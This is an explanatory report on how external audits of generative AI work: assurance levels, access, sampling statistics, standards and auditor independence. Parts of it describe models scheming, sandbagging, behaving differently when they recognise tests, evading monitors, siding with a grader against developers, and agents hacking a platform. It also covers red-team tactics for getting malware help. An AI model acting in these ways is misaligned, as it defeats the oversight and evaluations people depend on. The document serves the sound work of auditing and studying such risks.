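# External audits of generative AI: standard methods, auditors, and the evidence on transparency and trust

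## What an external audit is, and what transparency means here

In an external audit, an outside party examines an organisation, or something it makes, compares the evidence with stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Accountants audit the books of large companies every year. Developers of generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may soon face similar audits. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 December that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month.

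Advocates hope that audits will make AI companies more transparent and give people grounds to trust them. Researchers can test both hopes only after they define their terms, because people use "audit" loosely. In IPIE's *Towards A Global AI Auditing Framework* (2025), a panel of 16 experts found that current AI audits rarely involve independent auditors or supply sufficient evidence.

### The parts of an audit

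*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the international standards organisation ISO, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for gathering objective evidence and using it to judge how far an organisation meets a set of criteria. *The five elements*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), adds that the report needs at least one intended user besides the party responsible for the information.

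For example, a developer might publish two claims about its chatbot: that it answers questions about state law correctly at least 95% of the time in every US state, and that it refuses to help anyone write malicious software. The developer is the audited party, and the auditor might be a firm, a nonprofit, a public body or a university group. The criteria are the two claims and a rule for marking answers right or wrong. The evidence would include the chatbot's answers, the developer's own test records and interviews with staff. In the conclusion, the auditor states how far each claim holds. The audience might be law firms considering buying the product.

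ICAEW lists five qualities that make audit criteria suitable: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. "Our chatbot is safe" fails on reliability, since two competent auditors could read the same thousand answers and disagree. Even the 95 per cent claim is incomplete until someone decides how to score an answer that gets the rule right and the exception wrong.

Definitions of an AI audit differ in what auditors examine. *Auditing AI* (Sandvig, Aidinoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" concerning an AI system. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) quotes that definition and notes that other scholars include the auditor's independence in theirs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to examine the whole company, including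 its records, security and decision-making as well as its models. A developer with an accurate chatbot but poor protection against theft of the model could therefore pass an audit of the system and fail an audit of the company.

### Evaluations, red teams, inspections and certificates

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. If testers put 5,000 legal questions to the chatbot and report that it got 78 per cent right, they have carried out an evaluation. It becomes part of an audit once an auditor compares that score with the promised 95 per cent, checks how the testers chose their questions, and reports a conclusion.

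In a red-team exercise, invited testers act as attackers. They might hide a request for malicious software in a short story, or split it into harmless-looking pieces. An auditor can use the results as evidence. One successful attack disproves a claim that the chatbot always refuses such requests, but a week of failed attacks is much weaker evidence for that claim, since the next attacker may have more skill or patience.

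Inspection is harder to separate from auditing. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary for this kind of work, defines an inspection as the examination of an object to determine whether it meets detailed requirements or, in the inspector's professional judgement, general ones. In an audit, the requirements have to be fixed beforehand. The two definitions still overlap, and in practice the difference is often that an audit goes deeper. An inspector might check that a warning appears under every legal answer today, while an auditor would also check how the developer updates the answers when a state changes its law and whether staff follow that procedure.

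A certificate is a third party's statement, issued after a decision, that an object has been shown to meet the requirements. An audit can lead to a certificate, but the certificate contains much less information than an audit report. A chatbot that scores 95.1 per cent in its worst state would receive the same certificate as one that scores 99.9 per cent. A developer that fails receives no certificate, and the public may never learn that it applied. ISO/IEC notes that the statement alone gives no legal guarantee. In accreditation, a higher body attests that the certifier or auditor is competent and impartial.

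### Who does the auditing

In an internal, or first-party, audit, an organisation examines itself or commissions someone to do so on its behalf. In a customer-run, or second-party, audit, a buyer or another interested party examines a supplier, as a law firm would if it tested the chatbot before signing a contract. An independent body conducts a third-party audit. ISO includes certification and statutory audits in this group, although ISO/IEC counts regulators that protect consumers as second parties because they represent users' interests.

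Under ISO/IEC's definitions, work by an external consultant is still first-party work if the consultant acts for the audited organisation and under its control. The pledge to hire auditors by 31 December therefore does not establish whether they will be independent. That depends mainly on who controls what they examine and what they may report.

Assessors inside a company see more than outsiders do but have more reason to judge it favorably. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025), a US advocacy group, sorts assessments by independence in roughly this way. Assessors with low independence have direct, privileged access, which helps a business find and manage its own risks and leaves documentation for later scrutiny. Reasonably disinterested assessors can give others confidence that the business has made an effort. Brundage and colleagues describe the same trade-off in today's AI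 industry, where company statements lack credibility and outside assessors often don't have the access they need to judge risk.

Much of what researchers now call AI auditing is done without the cooperation of the company whose system is being audited. The researcher gives the system carefully chosen inputs and infers from the outputs how it behaves. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa, a co-author of *Auditing AI*, traces this method to studies from the 1960s in which social scientists tested whether employers and lenders obeyed new civil rights laws. Metaxa contrasts it with financial auditing, in which the company has to hand over its data.

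### Why a generative model is harder to audit than a set of accounts

A generative model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it on existing text, images or sound until it can produce new material of the same kind. A language model builds its answer one piece at a time, each a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next piece, the software usually picks one partly at random and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

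Generative AI outputs are open-ended, so an auditor has no existing record of correct answers to check them against. Before testing chatbots on abortion law, Metaxa's group had to compile the rules in each US state by type of procedure, week of pregnancy and exception. The group then used this record to mark thousands of answers.

Because a chatbot's answers vary randomly, an auditor can learn little from one good answer. Suppose the imaginary chatbot complies with one malware request in a thousand. An auditor who sends 1,000 independent requests still has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failure (0.999 to the power of 1,000), and needs about 3,000 requests to reduce that to 5 per cent. Financial auditors also work from samples, but the chatbot's auditor has to guess which kinds of request to sample as well, and an attacker will look for the kinds the auditor left out.

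Financial accounts cover a period that has ended, but a chatbot may change soon after it is audited. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks", and they want every finding to have a validity period and to lapse when its assumptions no longer hold. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are also evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

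Because generative models have many uses, any single score may not hold across all of them. In the abortion-law study, which covered one topic in one country, the chatbots' answers were about 78 per cent accurate on average, but only 44 per cent in North Dakota and 99 per cent in Vermont. Accuracy was generally lower where the law was more restrictive. Brundage and colleagues contrast cars and aeroplanes, which have fairly well-defined uses, with frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), which companies are building into many sectors at once. Diakopoulos notes that audits may entirely miss some effects that become visible only over a long period.

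### Three kinds of access

How much an auditor can learn also depends on how much access to the model the developer gives them. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some other information, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access includes the model's weights or its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer.

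Black-box access is nearly enough to check the claim about state law, since what matters is the answer a user receives. It is less adequate for the claim about malicious software. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that a released product's safeguards can hide what the underlying model is able to do, and that query limits may prevent statistically significant results. An auditor might therefore want to fine-tune the model, training it a little further on chosen examples, to find out how easily its refusals can be removed.

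Sources differ on where grey-box access ends and white-box access begins. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* places fine-tuning and limited access to activations in the grey box, while Diakopoulos treats a fine-tuning check on safeguards as a reason for white-box access. Readers therefore can't tell from the term "grey-box" alone what access an auditor had. None of these levels covers evidence from outside the model, such as training data, security records and interviews, which an audit of the company would need. Access, scope and effort together determine a conclusion's assurance level, which is how much confidence it warrants.

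### Three meanings of "improves transparency"

Transparency is how much accurate, usable information about an organisation reaches people outside it. A test of whether audits improve transparency therefore needs to check separately whether outsiders get more information, whether that information is more accurate, and whether it is more usable.

The amount of information developers publish is the easiest aspect of transparency to measure. A researcher can compare how much developers publish before and after audits begin, or compare audited developers with others. But an audit does not necessarily lead developers to publish more. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full report to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and giving the public a summary or a redacted version.

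Testing accuracy requires comparing the developer's statements with an independent measurement. The public can end up with more accurate information but less of it, because a developer that expects an auditor to check the 95 per cent claim may withdraw it.

Information is usable if outsiders can find it, understand it and use it to make better decisions. Diakopoulos stresses that audits only produce information, which courts, agencies, citizens' groups and others must then understand and apply. A fair test would give people an audit report and see whether their choices improve. For someone in North Dakota with a question about abortion, "78 per cent accurate nationwide" is true but close to useless, while the figure for North Dakota might change what that person does.

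Brundage and colleagues argue for audits because disclosure is limited by the many details about safety and security that are legitimately confidential or need an expert to interpret them. The auditor reads what the public cannot and passes on a conclusion. An audit is therefore partly a substitute for disclosure, and outsiders who cannot see the evidence have to rely on the auditor.

### Trust and trustworthiness

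Trust is whether people rely on an organisation, and trustworthiness is whether that reliance is warranted. Trust can easily rise when it isn't warranted. If a seal on the chatbot persuades more North Dakotans to follow answers that are wrong more often than right, trust has gone up and people are worse off. An honest audit of the same chatbot ought to lower trust there, and that would count as a success.

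Sandvig and colleagues see potential for audits to "improve public trust in AI", as quoted in HASTAC's *Auditing AI* (2026), a review of their book. Brundage and colleagues prefer "well-calibrated trust", which is a better target because it rises and falls with the evidence, but is harder to measure. A survey can show that people feel more confident after seeing an auditor's report, but someone must separately establish whether that confidence is deserved. Readers may also think an audit establishes more than the auditor set out to check. Accountants call this the expectations gap. The public tends to think that a clean audit rules out fraud, but the auditor's mandate is narrower.

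### From audit to response

For an audit to change anything through publicity, the auditor must reach a correct finding, outsiders must learn of it, and someone must respond. An early case met all three conditions. In 1960, American Airlines developed SABRE, a computer system that travel agents used to book flights. Rival airlines noticed that their flights were repeatedly missing from its search results and compiled data on the pattern. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983, according to Penn Engineering. The airline's president, Robert Crandall, testified that preferential display was "the competitive raison d'etre for having created the system", and the Board eventually banned such display bias. Although the rivals had a commercial stake in the outcome, their complaint seems to have succeeded because a regulator had the power to investigate and ban the practice.

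The chain can break before the audit starts if the criteria leave out what matters. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly designed assessment system could miss the most consequential risks, or protect AI companies more than people. The chain can also break during the audit if an auditor with too little access, skill or independence reports compliance when the criteria are not met. At the publication stage, much depends on the contract. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers who grant access to non-public information can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

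A published finding may still have no effect, because nobody with authority reads it or because the developer has already replaced the model. It may also lead people to trust a system when they shouldn't. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes how inadequate audits, or audits without clear standards, give false assurance and let a company claim credit for work it has not done. Wrongly passing a chatbot and publicizing the result widely is probably worse than not auditing it, since people then rely on it more than they otherwise would.

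An audit can make a chatbot more trustworthy even if outsiders learn nothing new about it. The developer may fix a fault that the auditor reports in private or, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, take more care in advance because it expects an audit.

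## What a standardised audit of a generative AI model would involve

No published standard yet covers a complete audit of a generative AI model, from the first contract to the follow-up. Researchers have designed most of the parts since 2023, and standards bodies have agreed on a few of them. Suppose an auditor takes on the legal chatbot, whose developer has made promises about accuracy and malicious software.

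### Agreeing on the scope

The auditor and the developer have to agree on what the audit covers. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024), an early attempt at a full design, divides the work into three layers. A governance audit examines the developer's procedures, lines of responsibility and quality management. A model audit examines what the model can and cannot do, after its initial training and before release. An application audit examines a product built on the model, and continues for as long as people use it. If a legal software firm had built the chatbot on another company's model, the first two audits would cover that company and its model, and the third would cover the chatbot.

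One objection was that auditors should look only at applications, since harm depends on how people use a model. Mökander and colleagues replied that some risks, such as those from the choice of training data, are easier to manage at the source. They left open who should do the auditing and how to make sure anyone acts on the results.

The blueprint's model audit takes place before release, when a company may already be using the model internally. Partly for this reason, Brundage and colleagues start from the whole company. They describe four ways a correct finding about one component can mislead people about the rest. The auditor may have examined the safest product while a riskier one runs elsewhere in the company. The developer may change a filter or connect a new tool after the tests. A model that refuses harmful requests in a single chat may still do harm as part of an agent, a system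 that carries out long tasks in many steps. And even if a product is well protected, thieves may be able to copy the model's weights and run it without the safeguards.

### Turning promises into criteria

Many promises that developers make are too vague to audit. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined whether an outsider could verify 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers, using only the information released with each claim. Only 21 per cent, about 13 claims, were directly verifiable, and ambiguity was among the most common problems. The promise about malicious software is also ambiguous until someone decides whether a program that tests a network for weaknesses counts as malicious.

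Developers and outside experts see the auditor's role differently. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm a developer's evaluations or claims, add independent methods and supplement the developer's expertise. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own metrics and criteria. This matters because a developer that chose the legal questions could leave out the exceptions its chatbot tends to miss.

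Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, makes claims the backbone of its design. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), outside evaluators work inside the company, try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims, and report publicly. The risk in question is scheming, in which a model covertly subverts its developers in pursuit of goals they did not intend. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

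1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming suggest that the model has no propensity for it.
3. The model never attempted it while in use inside the company.
4. Overseers would detect subversive reasoning.

An evaluator would check the first claim by looking at the tasks and rewards used in training, the second by running tests, and the third by searching internal logs. For the fourth, the evaluator might plant examples of subversive reasoning to see whether the company's monitors catch them. If the monitors miss them, the third claim becomes weaker too, since the logs may seem clean only because problems in them went undetected.

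This design gives both sides specific claims to argue about, but an audit limited to those claims would miss any risk the developer hadn't addressed. For example, the chatbot's developer has not promised to keep clients' questions private. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors check company practice against regulations and industry best practice as well as the company's own claims. They name four areas of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

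### How much access, and for how long

An auditor who has had a login for three weeks can support a much weaker conclusion than one who has spent a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 to show this difference. The costs are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Scope | Duration | Typical access | Rough cost | What auditors could still miss |
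|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One AI system and the decisions behind it | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, plus word probabilities and written reasoning; some internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practice | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, safety documents, past incidents, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
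| AAL-3, high | All company activities | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | All company activities, on the assumption that the company may cheat | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Wholly new methods of evasion |

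At AAL-1, the chatbot's auditor could measure accuracy but would largely take the developer's word that the public gets the same version. At AAL-2, the auditor would check that the versions match, for example by comparing statistical signatures of their outputs. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They concede that some other industries' standards would not count an AAL-1 engagement as an audit. When they wrote, they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 would be possible in 2027 only if significant investment began soon.

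The levels indicate how confident an auditor can be in the audit's conclusion. An auditor could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor, so a company that advertised an "AAL-3 audit" without disclosing the findings would tell customers almost nothing about safety.

### Choosing and running the tests

Testing the accuracy promise requires a large set of legal questions with known answers, including enough from each state to report a separate result for it. Testing the promise about malicious software also requires red teaming, because a person looking for a weakness will adapt to each refusal.

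The auditor should test the product in the form that people use. In a post on third-party evaluations, OpenAI points out that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and judged a single answer to a single question, whereas current models use tools and keep track of information across many steps. If the legal chatbot can run code, it might refuse to write a program in one reply but assemble the same program in ten steps. The auditor may also want to repeat the tests with the safeguards switched off.

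A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a system that can both deceive and recognise tests could appear harmless under evaluation and act otherwise once deployed. It proposes deeper access, including white-box steering, in which evaluators alter the model's internal activations while it runs and observe how its behaviour changes. At AAL-2, auditors would also look for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) and rerun a sample of the developer's evaluations to check that staff ran them as described.

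Results can depend on when in training the auditor looks. Apollo Research argues that tests of the finished model will not be enough to assess scheming, and wants outside parties to examine the training run too, including checkpoints (copies of the model saved along the way). MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes one of its experiments, on checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. After further fine-tuning by the researchers, a late checkpoint sided with its grader against the developer's preferences 87 per cent of the time in one scenario, compared with 40 per cent for an earlier checkpoint. An auditor who saw only one of these checkpoints could not have known that the tendency was growing.

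### What a thousand clean answers prove

Suppose the auditor sends the chatbot 1,000 independently sampled prompts and gets no harmful answers. By the same calculation as for the malware requests earlier, this would happen only about 5 per cent of the time if the true failure rate were 0.3 per cent, and less often if the rate were higher. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3 in 1,000. For any large sample with no failures, the bound is about three divided by the number of prompts.

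At 10 million similar requests a day, a rate of 3 in 1,000 would mean 30,000 harmful answers a day. That is the upper bound at this level of confidence, and the real number could be zero. To lower the bound to one harmful answer a day, the auditor would need about 30 million answers, none of them harmful.

The calculation assumes that the auditor draws each prompt independently, and from the same mix of requests that users will send. Auditors can easily break the independence assumption without noticing. If they write 50 prompts and make 20 light variations of each, and the chatbot responds the same way to every variation of a prompt, they effectively have only 50 observations, and the upper bound rises to about 6 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the marker judges the answers correctly. If the marker catches only half of the harmful ones, the bound doubles.

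Random sampling estimates how often a chatbot fails ordinary users, but not how often it fails people who are trying to make it fail. Suppose a chatbot fails only when a request is written as a play script in a rare dialect, and one ordinary request in a million has that form. A random sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss the failure, and if the chatbot receives ten million requests a day, it will fail ordinary users only about ten times a day. But an attacker who finds the trick can use it in every request and post it online. The failure rate among attackers could then approach 100 per cent, even though the auditor's figure for ordinary users is still correct. Random sampling and red teaming therefore measure different things, and an audit report that combined them into a single score would mislead readers about both.

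### Reading the files and talking to staff

Auditors can't test some criteria by prompting the chatbot. To find out whether the developer corrects the chatbot's answers when a state changes its law, for example, an auditor might pick five recent changes and follow each one through the company's records, from the day the law changed to the day the chatbot began answering correctly.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* contains many checks of this kind. An auditor looks for records of staff training, checks when the company last reviewed its policies, and confirms that those policies cover automated model updates and retraining. Such checks are cheap, and two auditors will usually agree on the answer. They can also turn into counting documents, which is one reason for interviews. Brundage and colleagues want AAL-2 auditors to speak to people in safety, security,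 policy and product teams, and to compare the written rules with how those people make decisions. For example, engineers may remember that someone lowered the pass mark the night before a release, when the checklist records only that the model passed every test.

Apollo Research would examine a model's history in more depth. In the process review that MINT Research describes, the developer documents every change it made to its approach during training and what it had seen that prompted the change. Each correction may be reasonable by itself. But if a developer keeps noticing worrying reasoning and training on reasoning that looks better, the model may learn only to write more acceptable reasoning, and a test of the finished model might not reveal this.

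### Reaching and reporting a conclusion

The results will rarely all agree. Suppose the chatbot answers 182 of 200 North Dakota questions correctly, or 91 per cent. The margin of error runs from roughly 86 to 94 per cent, which suggests the chatbot falls short of the promised 95 per cent there. But the auditor has tested 50 states, and even if the chatbot were exactly 95 per cent accurate in every state, about one state could score this low by chance. A careful auditor would test the chatbot on new North Dakota questions before reporting a failure.

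Brundage and colleagues would give the developer a structured chance at this stage to correct factual errors, but not to influence the conclusion. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to bring in several evaluation organisations and let them report disagreements with each other or with company staff. Publishing disagreements seems useful because readers could otherwise mistake a narrow majority view for settled fact.

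For the report itself, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose six fields, which they derived from 25 earlier papers and refined in interviews with 10 experts:

- **Who:** the auditors' expertise and background.
- **What:** the scope and purpose of the evaluation, and the changes that would make its results obsolete.
- **How:** the procedure, and how to interpret the scores.
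- **Access and resources:** what the auditors could see, and the time, money and computing power they had.
- **Integrity:** how they were chosen and who paid them.
- **Review and communication:** whether anyone independent checked the methods, and how to request a correction.

In every field the auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. The average was 0.86. Reports did best on limitations (1.30) and on what they evaluated (1.25), and worst on access and resources (0.35) and integrity (0.15). Thirteen of the 20 gave no information about access and resources, and 17 gave none about how the evaluators were selected or paid. All seven reports by outside evaluators (Apollo Research,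 the nonprofit METR and the UK's AI Security Institute) scored zero on integrity. The other 13 were developers' own papers and model documentation, for which a question about choosing an auditor may seem irrelevant. The scores measure how much a report disclosed, so a badly run evaluation could score well if its report described it fully.

### When to audit again

A report on the chatbot starts to go out of date as soon as the developer changes anything. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists several occasions for new tests, including major model updates, new tools such as web search, and services that let customers fine-tune the model. It also lists developments outside the company, such as new methods for getting past safeguards, which can make an unchanged model more dangerous. The legal chatbot needs new tests when the law changes too, because the change can make its answers wrong.

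Proposals differ widely on how often audits should take place. The Cloud Security Alliance asks for independent assessments at least once a year. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, calls for continuous assessment from inside the company, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. Brundage and colleagues would vary the frequency by subject. They propose occasional deep reviews of matters that change slowly, such as safety culture, a fresh review after a major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes daily. Their approach makes the most efficient use of auditors' effort of the three, provided that the developer cannot decide alone which changes count as major.

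### What current standards fix

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), the best-known standard for AI companies, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal checks an organisation uses to govern its AI. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these systems. Neither standard contains a list of prompts for testing a model or a maximum failure rate.

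Certifying a developer's process is therefore different from testing its model. The chatbot's developer could earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate by showing that it assesses risks, assigns responsibility and follows up on faults, even if the chatbot still gets North Dakota's law wrong. A chatbot could also pass every test this week although its developer has no reliable way of noticing when an update breaks it. A buyer would want evidence of both, and should not accept the certificate in place of test results.

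Technical standards have so far mostly avoided setting required results. The AI Standards Hub describes an ISO/IEC specification on the quality of AI systems that gives guidelines but no exact metrics or thresholds, because these vary with the system. *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*, an outline from the US standards agency NIST, moved specific methods to an appendix because they are varied and some are immature. A broader NIST framework, intended for organisations to adapt to their own uses, was open for comment in August 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

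Guidance is more specific on how to run and report automated tests. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sets out shared practices, starting with defining the objective and selecting evaluations to suit it. NIST's AI 800-2 gives similar guidance, and *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, cites both as sources of good practice on disclosing results. Evaluators who follow this guidance should produce results that others can interpret, but it does not specify how good a result has to be.

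The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. It covers independence, access and transparency, according to the *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) from METR, which contributed to the standard. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard's conflict-of-interest rules have serious gaps, such as an employment check that misses recent jobs.

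The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to fixing the contents of a safety file. Its chairs call it a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, in a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer of one of the most capable models sends the EU's AI Office a model report before placing the model on the market. The report describes the model, how the developer assessed and reduced the risk of large-scale harm, and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. According to MINT Research, signatories must also give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. Because the developer writes the model report, an auditor would still need to check its claims.

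### Should every model face the same tests?

Common tests would make results comparable. If one developer reports a score of 96 per cent on its own legal questions and a rival reports 91 per cent on harder ones, a law firm cannot tell which chatbot to buy. NIST began to address this in July 2026 with a programme that tests different models on the same data, using the same metrics, and publishes the results. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) adds that the test data is not part of any model's training set. Common tests also make it harder for a developer to seek out a lenient auditor.

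Developers can train for a test once they know it. This sometimes happens by accident, when the questions end up in the model's training data. MINT Research cites experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues in which such contamination improved scores. A developer can also gain an advantage without any training, by submitting many versions and publishing the best result. MINT Research cites a finding that Meta tested 27 private variants on a public leaderboard before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only through random error in the test, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors above the true level. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* lists overfitting to audits and false confidence among the risks of auditing.

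Keeping the questions secret helps with both problems, but the auditor normally has to send them to the developer's own servers. In August 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, reported testing a way to avoid this. According to MINT Research, it tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a sealed area of Google's computers, so that Google could not read the prompts and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. The trial fell short of the full design because the evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code and Google's own services helped to verify the setup. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are any good.

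A reasonable compromise is to standardise the procedure, the scoring rules and the report, but regularly replace the questions. Comparisons between years then become less exact because one year's questions may be harder than the last, though an examiner can partly correct for this by running older models on the new set. The report may also need to vary. Participants in a discussion that the UK AISI summarised thought templates would be useful but left open how flexible they should be, given the range of evaluations they would have to cover.

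The main argument for an audit standards board is that someone would have to decide when a test is out of date. A legislature is likely to be too slow, and developers have an interest in keeping the tests they already pass. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which writes standards for the auditors of US listed companies and inspects their work. The government would give final approval to the AI board's standards, and the board could discipline auditors, for example by revoking their accreditation. From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research. Without a shared standard by then, two auditors could examine equally safe companies and reach opposite conclusions.

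## Who could carry out the audits, and what makes an auditor independent

The six companies that promised to hire external auditors by 31 December can choose almost anyone. They had already signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (now the administration's term for AI) with President Trump on 29 September 2026. In the opinion piece *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objected that the accord does not specify who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from stricter rules on who may audit. The objection is still fair, because two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

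### How an auditor comes to depend on a developer

The most obvious threat to an auditor's independence is relying on the developers it audits for income. Suppose a small evaluator earns $3 million a year, in equal parts from three developers. A finding that angers one of them could cost the evaluator a third of its income. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many assessors as small and therefore vulnerable to this kind of dependence.

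An evaluator that takes no money from developers may still depend on them for access, and losing that access would harm some evaluators more than others. In a comment under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood, a research group working on AI risk, wrote that being shut out by developers would be disappointing but would not threaten the group's existence. An organisation that exists only to test unreleased models would be at much greater risk. Personal ties also matter, because auditors may have friends or former colleagues at the company they examine, or may later work there.

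The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September addresses most of these problems with five minimum conditions for evaluators who work inside a developer. Besides the call for several evaluation organisations with differing views, the letter asks for the following:

- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts. No frontier developer owns or governs them, has other significant business with them, or makes any payment depend on what they find.
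- **Openness.** Evaluators can publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may ask for redactions only for a limited time and on listed grounds, such as security and privacy.
- **Protection from retaliation.** The company does not sue evaluators over unflattering conclusions, and the funding arrangements give them confidence that their money will continue.
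- **Access.** Evaluators see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments see, apart from sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. They can also talk to staff one to one.

The first condition forbids payments that depend on the findings, but it allows a developer to pay a fixed fee and hire a different auditor the next year. An auditor's independence therefore depends largely on the protection against retaliation, and the letter does not specify a funding mechanism. Employee-level access also increases the risk of leaks, because it lets more people reach a model's weights. Several signatories lead organisations, including the evaluator Transluce, that might be hired under these conditions, although they signed in a personal capacity alongside academics such as Geoffrey Hinton.

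### The candidates compared

No type of auditor does well on skill, access, funding and conflicts of interest all at once.

| Candidate | Main skill | Usual access | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce | Testing the abilities and behaviour of frontier models | Sometimes deep, if the developer agrees | Donors, grants or clients, depending on the organisation | Close personal ties to developers; reliance on their permission |
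| Accounting and certification firms | Checking records, controls and evidence | Documents and staff, by contract | Usually the audited company | Wish to keep the client; less experience of testing models |
| Government institutes | Security expertise, including classified knowledge | By agreement, or by law where one exists | Taxpayers | Political pressure |
| Academics and journalists | Independent testing; investigation | Mostly public products, sometimes leaked documents | Universities, grants, readers | No right to see internal evidence |
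| Insurers and bodies tied to them | Estimating losses | What a customer must reveal to get cover | Customers | Little interest in harms they don't insure |

### Specialist evaluators and the dispute over METR

The specialists probably have the best technical skills, but many of them know the people they would be auditing. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives complained that existing evaluation groups were too close to the leading companies. Critics singled out people at METR, which had investigated how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They objected to links with developers and with effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good that has long treated AI as a serious danger.

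One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Another person had recently left Anthropic to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers, and that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation had ended.

The reply is a good answer to the suspicion that OpenAI bought a favourable report. It is a weaker answer to concerns about future reviews, because the same investigator would now have an obvious conflict in any new review of OpenAI and should step aside. The Anthropic move matters less for a review of OpenAI than for a review of Anthropic, and much would depend on whether the person still held shares. Bak-Coleman's complaint that the Forum's AEF-1 standard doesn't cover recent jobs applies to such cases.

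AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. Both points seem right, but they also explain why outsiders find it hard to judge whether a favorable report means that the model is safe or that the auditor is sympathetic to the company.

### Accountants, certifiers and contractors

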